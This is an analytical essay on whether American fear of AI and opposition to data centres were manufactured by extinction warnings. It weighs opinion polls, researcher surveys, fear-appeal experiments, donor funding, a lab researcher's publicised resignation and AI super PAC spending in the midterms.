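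In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

Loss of control ranks higher when pollsters ask what the government should do. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. However, keeping control could mean something much more limited than preventing extinction, such as having a person check a chatbot's medical advice.

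One respondent had both worries. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worried mainly about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator* because "people relate to that". His picture of killer robots came from a 1984 Hollywood film, released decades before there were AI companies to issue warnings.

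The share of Americans who say they fear extinction from AI depends heavily on the question asked. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults in which a majority thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports about half that share in a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument.

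| Poll | Date | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov (SmarterArticles) | October 2025 | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument (Jain) | May–June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | How concerned people are that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
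| ABC/Post/Ipsos (The Pulse of NH) | October 2026 | How high the risk of human extinction is | 33% high |

The surveys show a majority worried only if they include people who are "somewhat" worried. The shares giving stronger answers vary less, from about a quarter to two-fifths. Even these people seldom treat AI as urgent. In the poll for The Argument, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high. That leaves roughly 2% who did both. If a campaign to frighten the public produced these views, it persuaded many people of its conclusion but didn't get most of them to care much.

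### Opposition to data centres

People object to data centres more than to AI in general. In the October poll, 66% opposed building new ones in the United States and 72% opposed one in their own community. The published account does not include respondents' reasons, so any explanation has to rely on who objects and where.

Fear of extinction again explains at most part of the opposition to local data centres. Even if all of the 33% who see a high risk of extinction opposed a local data centre, they would make up less than half of the 72% who oppose one.

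Opposition is also higher for a local data centre than for data centres nationally, and higher in the countryside (78%) than in cities (69%). This fits worries about noise, land, water and the power supply better than fear of a rogue AI, which would be no more dangerous to people living near its servers than to anyone else.

But the difference between local and national opposition is only six points, so most opponents evidently dislike data centres even when they are built elsewhere. They may worry about regional electricity prices, or they may object to AI itself. The age differences suggest that at least some object to AI itself. Adults under 30 are the most likely to think AI is bad for society (65%), and they are more opposed to a local data centre than people of 65 and over (80% compared with 69%).

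Democrats are also more likely than Republicans to oppose a local data centre (81% to 58%). Trump is the most prominent supporter of building more, and some Democrats may oppose data centres partly for that reason. But most Republicans also oppose having one nearby, despite his support.

### Before and after the warnings

The jump in Pew's figures coincides with the first wave of extinction warnings. Pew interviewed people on 12–18 December 2022 and again from 31 July to 6 August 2023 (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). The call for a moratorium in March 2023 and the Statement on AI Risk in May both came between the two surveys.

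Most people also first experienced ChatGPT between these two Pew surveys. OpenAI had released it less than two weeks before the December interviews. In the following months, students began handing in essays written by AI, and office workers saw a program do parts of their jobs. Pew took no measurement in between, so its data can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT itself.

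Whatever caused the later rise in worry about AI, much of the worry predates both ChatGPT and any statement about extinction signed by the heads of AI companies. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, 37% of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited, and 18% were more excited than concerned. Pew described AI slightly differently that year, as computer programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures, but it got almost the same result when it used the current wording in December 2022.

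September 2026 ought to be a better test, because the warnings came close together and reached a large audience. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning on 8 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that his former colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September.

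Quinnipiac asked in March, and again at the end of September, whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53% said more harm, almost the same share as in March. If the September warnings set off the panic that Sacks described, it did not show in the answers to this question.

But other polling from the same month points the other way. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in a survey taken for The Economist on 18–21 September.

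Both could be right. Quinnipiac's question was about daily life, as is Pew's long-running one, so a warning about catastrophe could alarm many people without changing their answers to either. Someone who starts to worry about extinction may still find a chatbot helpful for making a shopping list.

A large majority of Americans was uneasy about the pace of AI months before Coxon resigned. In May, 71% of Americans in an Economist and YouGov poll thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC's figure in late September was 64%. The lower figure is not good evidence that the warnings calmed people down, because the two pollsters recruit their respondents differently and may have worded the question differently.

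Even with better timing, most polls would not settle what caused people's opinions, because they are cross-sectional, meaning they record many people's opinions at one time. Suppose a woman tells a pollster that she fears extinction and opposes a data centre. A warning may have given her both opinions. Or she may have distrusted technology companies for years and believed the warning for that reason. Such distrust is common. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

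Asking her for her reasons helps only a little, since people often repeat whichever argument they heard last. Interviewing her before and after September would show whether she had changed her mind, but she would also have read about the cyberattack in the meantime. Survey experiments avoid this problem by showing a warning to randomly chosen respondents.

### China and the United States

Sacks's comparison of 83% approval in China with 39% in the United States has the same weakness on a larger scale. Roytburg reports Sacks's figures without naming the survey, but they match those in Stanford University's AI Index Report 2025, which took them from a 2024 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos. Ipsos asked people whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, which is a different question from whether they worry about the "Godlike" AI that Sacks says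 the donors warn about.

Ipsos had asked the same question before ChatGPT was released. In those earlier results, which Stanford published in its 2023 edition, 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans agreed. The gap was 43 points before the extinction warnings of 2023 and 44 points a year after them. American approval rose four points during the period when, according to Sacks, propaganda was turning the country against AI. Donors were already funding work on existential risk before 2022, but the best-known public warnings came later.

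People in other countries also have doubts about AI. In the 2024 survey, 40% of Canadians and 36% of the Dutch saw more benefits than drawbacks. Warnings in English do reach other countries, but a campaign aimed at Washington would be unlikely to have its greatest effect in the Netherlands. Pew's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) partly supports Sacks, reporting less concern in many of 24 other countries than in the United States. Americans may well be unusually worried, but this comparison doesn't explain why.

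Part of the gap probably comes from who answered. Ipsos conducts the survey online and cautions that its respondents in China are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. Such people tend to benefit first from new technology. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes.

Distrust could account for more of it. Americans have little confidence in AI companies, and about half said in the October poll that they trusted neither party to handle AI. People who think the benefits of AI depend on its owners and regulators would therefore expect little good from it. Those who think AI will take jobs also have an obvious reason to see drawbacks.

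To weigh these explanations properly, a researcher would need to survey people in both countries about trust, jobs and the warnings they had seen. Without such a study, the timing is the best evidence available, and it favours causes that were already present by 2022.

### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers bear on a different part of the accusation, that the people warning of a catastrophe invented it for gain. This would be easier to believe if only a few executives and activists expected one.

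AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers four times since 2016. It now writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at six leading venues for AI research. One question asks how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 results for that wording, and AI Impacts gives the response rate. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the project conducted its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026.

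| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 18,459 that worked | 19,874 invited |
| Replies | 2,778 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, median | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Even chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply | By 2047 | By 2042 |

The median, or middle answer, doubled between the surveys, but this makes the change look bigger than it was, since the mean rose by only about two points. People asked for a probability tend to pick round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few people change their answers. In the 2024 survey, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, so the median would have been below 10% if slightly more of them had answered 5%.

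The researchers also answered the survey some time before its results were published. They gave their answers more than a year and a half before the cyberattack on Hugging Face and the warnings that followed, so neither could have influenced them.

Newspapers often shorten the result to a 10% chance of extinction. The question also covers permanent disempowerment of humanity, which people could survive, and nobody knows how respondents divided their estimates between the two. In 2023, AI Impacts tested the effect of wording by randomly assigning respondents to three versions of this question, including one limited to the next hundred years. The median answer to each version was 5% or 10%.

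Wording matters much more for dates. In 2024 researchers gave an even chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the gap was wider in 2023, at more than 69 years. The two questions describe nearly the same thing, so researchers whose answers to them differ by half a century are not reliable forecasters, and their estimates of the chance of extinction deserve the same caution.

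The survey is evidence of what researchers believe, even if its forecasts are poor. AI Impacts publishes the answers without names, so a professor who gives a 10% chance of disaster doesn't gain publicity or customers by doing so, or bring a rival under regulation.

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, filmed public interviews with 22 current and former employees of leading laboratories. It has published 12 so far, and some of the people in them gave high odds of extinction. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that when the conversation turned to marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her. An anonymous survey respondent has some of the same incentive, since the whole field gains status and funding if its work seems momentous, but one answer among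 1,580 does very little to create that impression.

Anonymity doesn't prevent selection bias, which arises when the people who reply differ from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an extreme case from a Harvard event. People who chose to attend the public discussion of AI and existential risk gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before it began, about three times the researchers' figure.

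Nine in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 did not reply, and worried people may have been more likely to take part. In an online discussion of the earlier results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered whether concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond. If that were true of the 2024 survey, the share who gave at least 10% would fall from 51% to about 26% after correcting for it. The median would then be below 10%, but about a quarter of the field would still see a substantial risk.

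Grace thinks the bias is much smaller than that. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she says that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", that the project paid participants, and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of machines smarter than people. Their median was also 5%, so enthusiasts for the subject can't have produced the overall result.

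She is defending her own survey, and she acknowledges that its listed affiliations connect it with the AI safety community. Her checks also concern the 2023 round, which had a higher response rate. But they deal well with the fear that activists flooded the survey. She found one bias that would lower the survey's risk estimates, since researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often and gave higher estimates of the risk.

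The survey is less informative about the companies at the centre of the dispute. Researchers at the leading laboratories now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its names, so they are probably under-represented. Their absence makes commercial motives a less plausible explanation for the results, but it also means the survey misses many of the people who know the newest systems best.

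Other surveys have found similar unease with different methods. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered in several rounds and could revise their views after seeing the group's. The experts judged that if companies and governments carried on as usual, 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a threshold far below extinction. In November, Sandle (2026) reported on another survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. More than half of AI researchers in that survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier models.

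Experts nevertheless expect more good from AI than the public does. In a 2024 Pew survey cited by The Next Web (2026), 56% of AI experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the general public. Many experts evidently think AI will probably turn out well but might end in disaster. The public is more pessimistic about the likely outcome, and it is hard to explain that pessimism as something people learned from researchers who worry about extinction.

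## Experiments on the effect of frightening messages

Polls do not establish whether fear of AI causes opposition to it, and adjusting for other differences between people only partly helps. For example, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to examine whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI development. The analysis adjusts for gender, politics, income, education and how often people encounter AI. But researchers can only adjust for what they measured, and something they did not ask about, such as a gloomy temperament, could make people both see more risk in AI and support slowing it.

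In a survey experiment, a computer randomly assigns some people to read a warning and others not to. The groups therefore start out alike on average in politics, temperament and everything else, including traits nobody measured. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the warning caused the difference.

Questioning the same people before and after a warning is a poor substitute for a controlled experiment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, among the 89 people who answered both times at a Harvard event on existential risk, the mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the arguments rather than from spending an evening among worried people.

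### Extinction headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction distract the public from harms that AI already causes. The complaint that they do is common in the press, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets it out and criticises it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The February experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans. All the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice.

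One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

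The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 predictions they had registered in advance. With that many tests, a few will succeed by luck, so an asterisk marks only the changes that were still statistically significant after they corrected for this.

| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
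| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, raising the average answer by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. A rise of that size could occur if 28 people in a hundred moved up by one point and the other 72 didn't change their answers.

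If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one did. In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, though the result narrowly missed significance after correction. It did not recur in June, when more participants each rated more statements. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". That wording fits the mixed results better than the unqualified claim in the paper's title.

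This experiment doesn't refute Kayser-Bril's complaint, which was mostly about officials. A headline could leave readers as worried about discrimination as before and still lead a minister to drop a bill on the subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the result doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The results offer Sacks some support, since extinction warnings changed what people believed about extinction. But someone can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe without opposing it. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about regulation and a petition for responsible AI, but their article focuses on the risk ratings.

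### Warnings about jobs

Warnings about jobs seem to have a stronger effect, at least on managers. For *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (2025), Merritt, Dominski and colleagues showed each of about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain one of three two-minute videos in November 2025. One video summarised research on how AI displaces workers, another covered research on how it raises productivity, and a neutral one described the main AI companies.

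Managers who had watched the video about displacement were less willing than the control group to adopt AI or argue for it at work. The difference was 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, which means that about two in three of these managers scored below the control group's average, compared with one in two in the control group. More than 70% of the managers had expressed positive feelings about AI before watching anything.

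Their hiring intentions also fell, by 0.2 standard deviations, and they did not plan to keep more staff. They seem to have become more cautious about change in general.

This is the best experimental support for Huang's claim that gloomy messages slow the use of AI. It does not support the accusation of fear-mongering, because the video summarised published research. A manager who hesitates to buy a tool after learning that it may displace her staff could be reacting sensibly to accurate information.

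### Electricity, reassurance and the messenger

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested alarming and reassuring messages on 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI uses as much energy as whole countries, others read that it can save energy, for example in buildings, and a control group read neither. Each message came from either a scientist or a journalist.

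The alarming text lowered people's rating of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points, on a scale from −100 to 100. It raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points, and the evidence for that rise is not very strong. People often accept the factual claim in a message without changing their minds much about what the government should do.

People who had read about energy use rated AI's effect on humanity in general about 10 points lower than the control group did, and said they would use AI less in future. So a person could tell a pollster that AI is bad for humanity partly because of an article about electricity. Their purchases might not change, however, since the article had no clear effect on whether people preferred an AI-controlled thermostat to a traditional one.

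Reassurance worked at least as well on some questions. The text about saving energy raised the environmental rating by 21 points and support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15. It also made people more willing to pay for a chatbot, a largely unrelated product. Merritt and colleagues' productivity video, however, had no significant average effect. They think this is because most managers had already heard about the benefits, and the video did make a difference where teams used little AI. Neither experiment used a message from an AI company, so neither tested how well the industry's own reassurances work.

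In their experiment, Brodeur and colleagues found little difference between the effects of messages from a scientist and those from a journalist. The only difference was in how much the reassuring text increased people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge. But the argument over fear-mongering is about company executives, whom most Americans distrust, and the experiment did not include messages from them. In April 2026, Meijuan Zhang ran an experiment with 635 Chinese adults that used six sources of risk information, including AI companies, scientists and governments. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) provides the raw data, with measures of credibility, trust and fear. The same design would be worth repeating in the United States.

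### What campaigners found when they tested their own messages

Some campaigners have concluded that warning of extinction is a poor way to rouse the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, want people to believe that AI could cause extinction and to demand that it be regulated. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly picked the most and least compelling from sets of four. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

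The study ranked messages but had no control group that saw no message, so it can't show how much any message changed people's minds. The lowest-ranked message might still persuade people. But given the ranking, extinction would be an odd message to choose for anyone who only wanted to stir up opposition.

Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend telling vivid stories of present harms, "regardless of how common they may be". They do so after explaining that people overestimate how common something is when examples come easily to mind, and that this has happened with the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had been using a chatbot. The harms are real, so the stories need not be false, but campaigners who choose stories this way are knowingly exaggerating the danger, which is close to what their critics mean by fear-mongering.

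### Fear appeals in health campaigns

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in health and safety campaigns. A fear appeal is a message that warns people they will be harmed unless they follow its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples with a total of 27,372 participants. On average, fear appeals moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the advice by 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35).

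If 50 people in a hundred would follow the advice without the frightening message, an effect of this size would raise that to about 61, assuming their inclinations follow a bell curve. The increase is smaller when opinion is already lopsided. If 80 would have followed the advice anyway, the message raises that to about 87.

The messages were much better at frightening people than at persuading them. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, people who got the frightening message averaged a full standard deviation higher than the comparison group, so about 84 in a hundred of them were more afraid than the average person in that group. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* discusses why such fear need not lead to action. One suggestion is that emotions mostly make people reflect on what they have done, and affect their behaviour only indirectly.

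Fear appeals work better when they assure people that something can be done about the threat. Messages that told people they could act, or that acting would help, had an average effect of 0.43, according to a summary of the 2015 results in Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*. That would raise the 50 people in a hundred to about 67. Bigsby and Albarracín then examined the two kinds of assurance separately, using 158 comparisons, and found that messages were stronger when they said the recommended action works, for example that a vaccine prevents tetanus, but that telling people they were capable of taking the action made no clear difference.

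Most extinction warnings, including the Statement on AI Risk, don't tell ordinary readers what they can do about the threat. A campaign against a local data centre can ask people to sign a petition or attend a council meeting, and can point to towns where objections succeeded. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that frightening messages had stronger effects on one-off actions than on habits, which favours the local campaign. If the health research carries over to AI, frightening messages should work better in campaigns against a particular data centre than in campaigns against AI as a whole.

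Another explanation from Trippenbach and colleagues for the weakness of extinction warnings is that people defend themselves against reminders of death. The health research gives little support to this. The 2015 analysis tested three predictions about death from the theory behind this explanation, confirmed none of them, and found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. However, *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute in which some researchers hold that fear appeals make people defensive and work only in very rare cases.

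### From the experiment to the street

Experiments can exaggerate the effect of a warning. Participants are paid to read a message they might otherwise scroll past. They usually answer within minutes, so an effect that faded within days would look the same as one that lasted for years. They also mostly report attitudes or intentions. The managers, for example, only had to tick a box, not cancel a software contract or explain themselves to a boss.

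Evidence on whether frightening messages change behaviour is scarce, even in health research. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, only one of which measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a fear appeal made no difference to vaccination. For AI, internet searches provide some rough evidence. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the well-known warnings of 2023, and that hardly anyone searched for "AI regulation" until news of chatbot-related suicides spread in August 2025.

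Other features of the experiments could make warnings look weaker than they are. A single reading may have little effect even if hundreds of headlines over several years change people's opinions. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) raises this possibility after finding that human-like descriptions of AI had at most modest immediate effects on opinion. Also, by 2024 many people in the control groups of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, who read no headlines, would already have heard that AI might end the world. The results therefore show the effect of one more warning, not the combined effect of all the warnings people have heard.

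### How much a campaign could achieve

The average effect of a fear appeal can be used to estimate roughly the most that a single wave of warnings could shift opinion. In December 2022, 38% of Americans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. If every adult had then received one warning of average strength, and its effect had never faded, the figure would have risen to about 49%. It actually reached 52% the following summer.

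Those assumptions strongly favor the accusers. If the warning had reached only half of all adults, and half of its effect had lasted until the next survey, the rise would have been about 3 points. It might have been even smaller, because Pew asked about AI in daily life, not about the dangers in the warnings. Repeated warnings could make the rise larger, though nobody has measured by how much.

It therefore seems plausible that the extinction warnings shift general attitudes by a few percentage points, and beliefs about extinction itself by more. Warnings about jobs might have a larger effect, particularly on people who decide whether to buy AI. A shift of a few points could decide a close local vote on a data centre, but it would account for very little of the 72% of Americans who don't want one in their community.

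## Who funds and organises the campaigns

Even if one frightening message changes few minds, a rich sponsor could pay people to repeat it for years. When a sponsor passes off such a campaign as the spontaneous view of ordinary people, critics call it astroturfing, after a brand of artificial grass. To show that opposition to AI is astroturf, an accuser would need evidence that a sponsor hid its role and that the participants would not have objected without the money.

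### Open Philanthropy's grants

Sacks's phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" refers largely to one grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Open Philanthropy built a network of organisations through its grants. Its published grant records list $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and about $5.2 million in 2022 to the Center for AI Safety, which published the Statement on AI Risk in 2023. It has also funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters in newsrooms to cover AI.

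The same records include a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. Open Philanthropy said it wanted some influence over how the company handled safety, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board. The grant page disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei, who later founded Anthropic with her brother Dario and others. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. These ties give some reason to suspect that the warnings and the commercial interests overlap. But a donor who simply wanted to turn the public against AI would be unlikely to help finance two of the leading companies building it.

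Weiss-Blatt attributes more than $1 billion to a few donors, but that money is for work on existential risk in general, including technical research that few people outside the field read. Sacks would have to show how much of it paid for messages that ordinary Americans saw.

A grant is poor evidence that the recipient is insincere, because a donor who fears extinction looks for people who already share the fear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, was warning about uncontrolled AI in the 2000s, before Open Philanthropy existed. Grants let such people work full time, hire staff and meet journalists, so without the money their warnings would probably have received less attention. A researcher who changed his opinion when the grant arrived, or a grant agreement that specified what a newsroom must publish, would be better evidence of insincerity.

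### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Sacks's suggestion that someone "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation is more specific, and part of it has held up. Coxon, who was 27, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had left Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes his next sentence, "This is not a marketing stunt." He added that executives chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private.

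*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and that he had found its efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. But he had come to think that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

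On 24 September Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics, reported that Coxon had received help with publicity. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, the evidence came from two people familiar with the matter and an email in which a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September, the day after he resigned. Bret Baier of Fox News had earlier asked Coxon whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, and Coxon answered, "Not at all." Neither he nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires.

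Pirate Wires made a stronger claim in its own post on X, which SmokingJoe (2026) copied to a conservative forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. One unnamed source said that DEY. had booked Nate Soares, a prominent AI safety figure, in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. If so, the firm probably knew about the announcement beforehand. But the claim relies on that one source, and DEY. has advised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, so it may have been seeking interviews for him anyway.

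The report is fairly good evidence that a professional firm helped Coxon get on television. If he denied it after the firm had started work, his answer was misleading at best. This matters more for him than for some whistleblowers because his claim about what executives say in private depends on his word. Frances Haugen, who leaked Facebook's internal research in 2021, also had a public relations firm, but anyone could read her documents. Hubinger's public reply does support the broader point that people inside Anthropic are afraid.

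The report doesn't show that anyone invented the warning, and Asianet Newsable notes that Pirate Wires did not dispute its content. DEY.'s client list would also be unusual for a firm promoting fear of extinction, since it includes both Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who has long criticised talk of extinction as a distraction.

There is no evidence that anyone bought his audience, either. The thread has had more than 170 million views, though one reader can account for several. The newsletter Obsolete argues that no astroturf campaign could get over 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a much better image. Its author is sympathetic to Coxon and has a book on AI coming out, but the argument is still reasonable, since a publicist who can arrange an interview can't make millions of people share a post.

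Money is a weak explanation for Jacob Coxon's conduct. On 9 September he told Axios that he would not profit if his statements raised Anthropic's value, because he had left the company before his shares became his to keep (reported in Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*). He may still own shares in OpenAI, where he also worked and which pays its staff partly in equity. But those shares would give him a reason to keep quiet about OpenAI's recklessness, unless he expected the alarm to make the company look powerful.

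### The midterm elections

AI executives and investors have put large sums into politics. Some of this money is easier to trace because it goes to super PACs, US political committees that must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the first big AI super PAC, began in August 2025. It supports light federal regulation and follows the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that rewarded or punished candidates in both parties according to how friendly they were to the industry. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) lists its main named donors for 2025: OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million between them, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen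 and Ben Horowitz, who gave $12.5 million each. Leading the Future has one affiliate for Democrats, one for Republicans, and a non-profit, Build American AI, that doesn't have to name its donors.

Public First, a rival network, started some months later to support candidates who favour stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself has given at least $20 million to an associated non-profit, Public First Action, on the condition that none of it is spent on elections. The gift can still help the candidates indirectly, because paying for the network's other work can leave more of its remaining money for them.

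| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the midterms (NDTV Profit) | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spent in the primaries | $27.4 million (UA.News) | About $23 million (the rest of Sledge's joint total) |
| Spent on the race of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

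The totals and election results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Sledge's analysis of FEC records puts the two networks' primary spending at $50.7 million. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, gives Leading the Future's share of that, and the rest must be roughly Public First's. About $40 million of Public First's own total is therefore not in the primary figures. Some of it probably went to other committees, such as the $3 million transferred to one supporting Scott Wiener, a Californian candidate for the House. Until someone matches Public First's total to its filings, it is safer to say that the two sides spent similar amounts than that the safety side spent more.

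Neither total includes everything the donors gave. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans $50 million. Another group, Innovation Council, reportedly planned to spend $100 million on candidates loyal to Trump, and has not named its donors. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found that the group had written web pages, later taken offline, that called worries about jobs, data-centre energy and safety "hoaxes". Sacks, who had accused the other side of spreading propaganda with billionaires' money, publicly endorsed Innovation Council.

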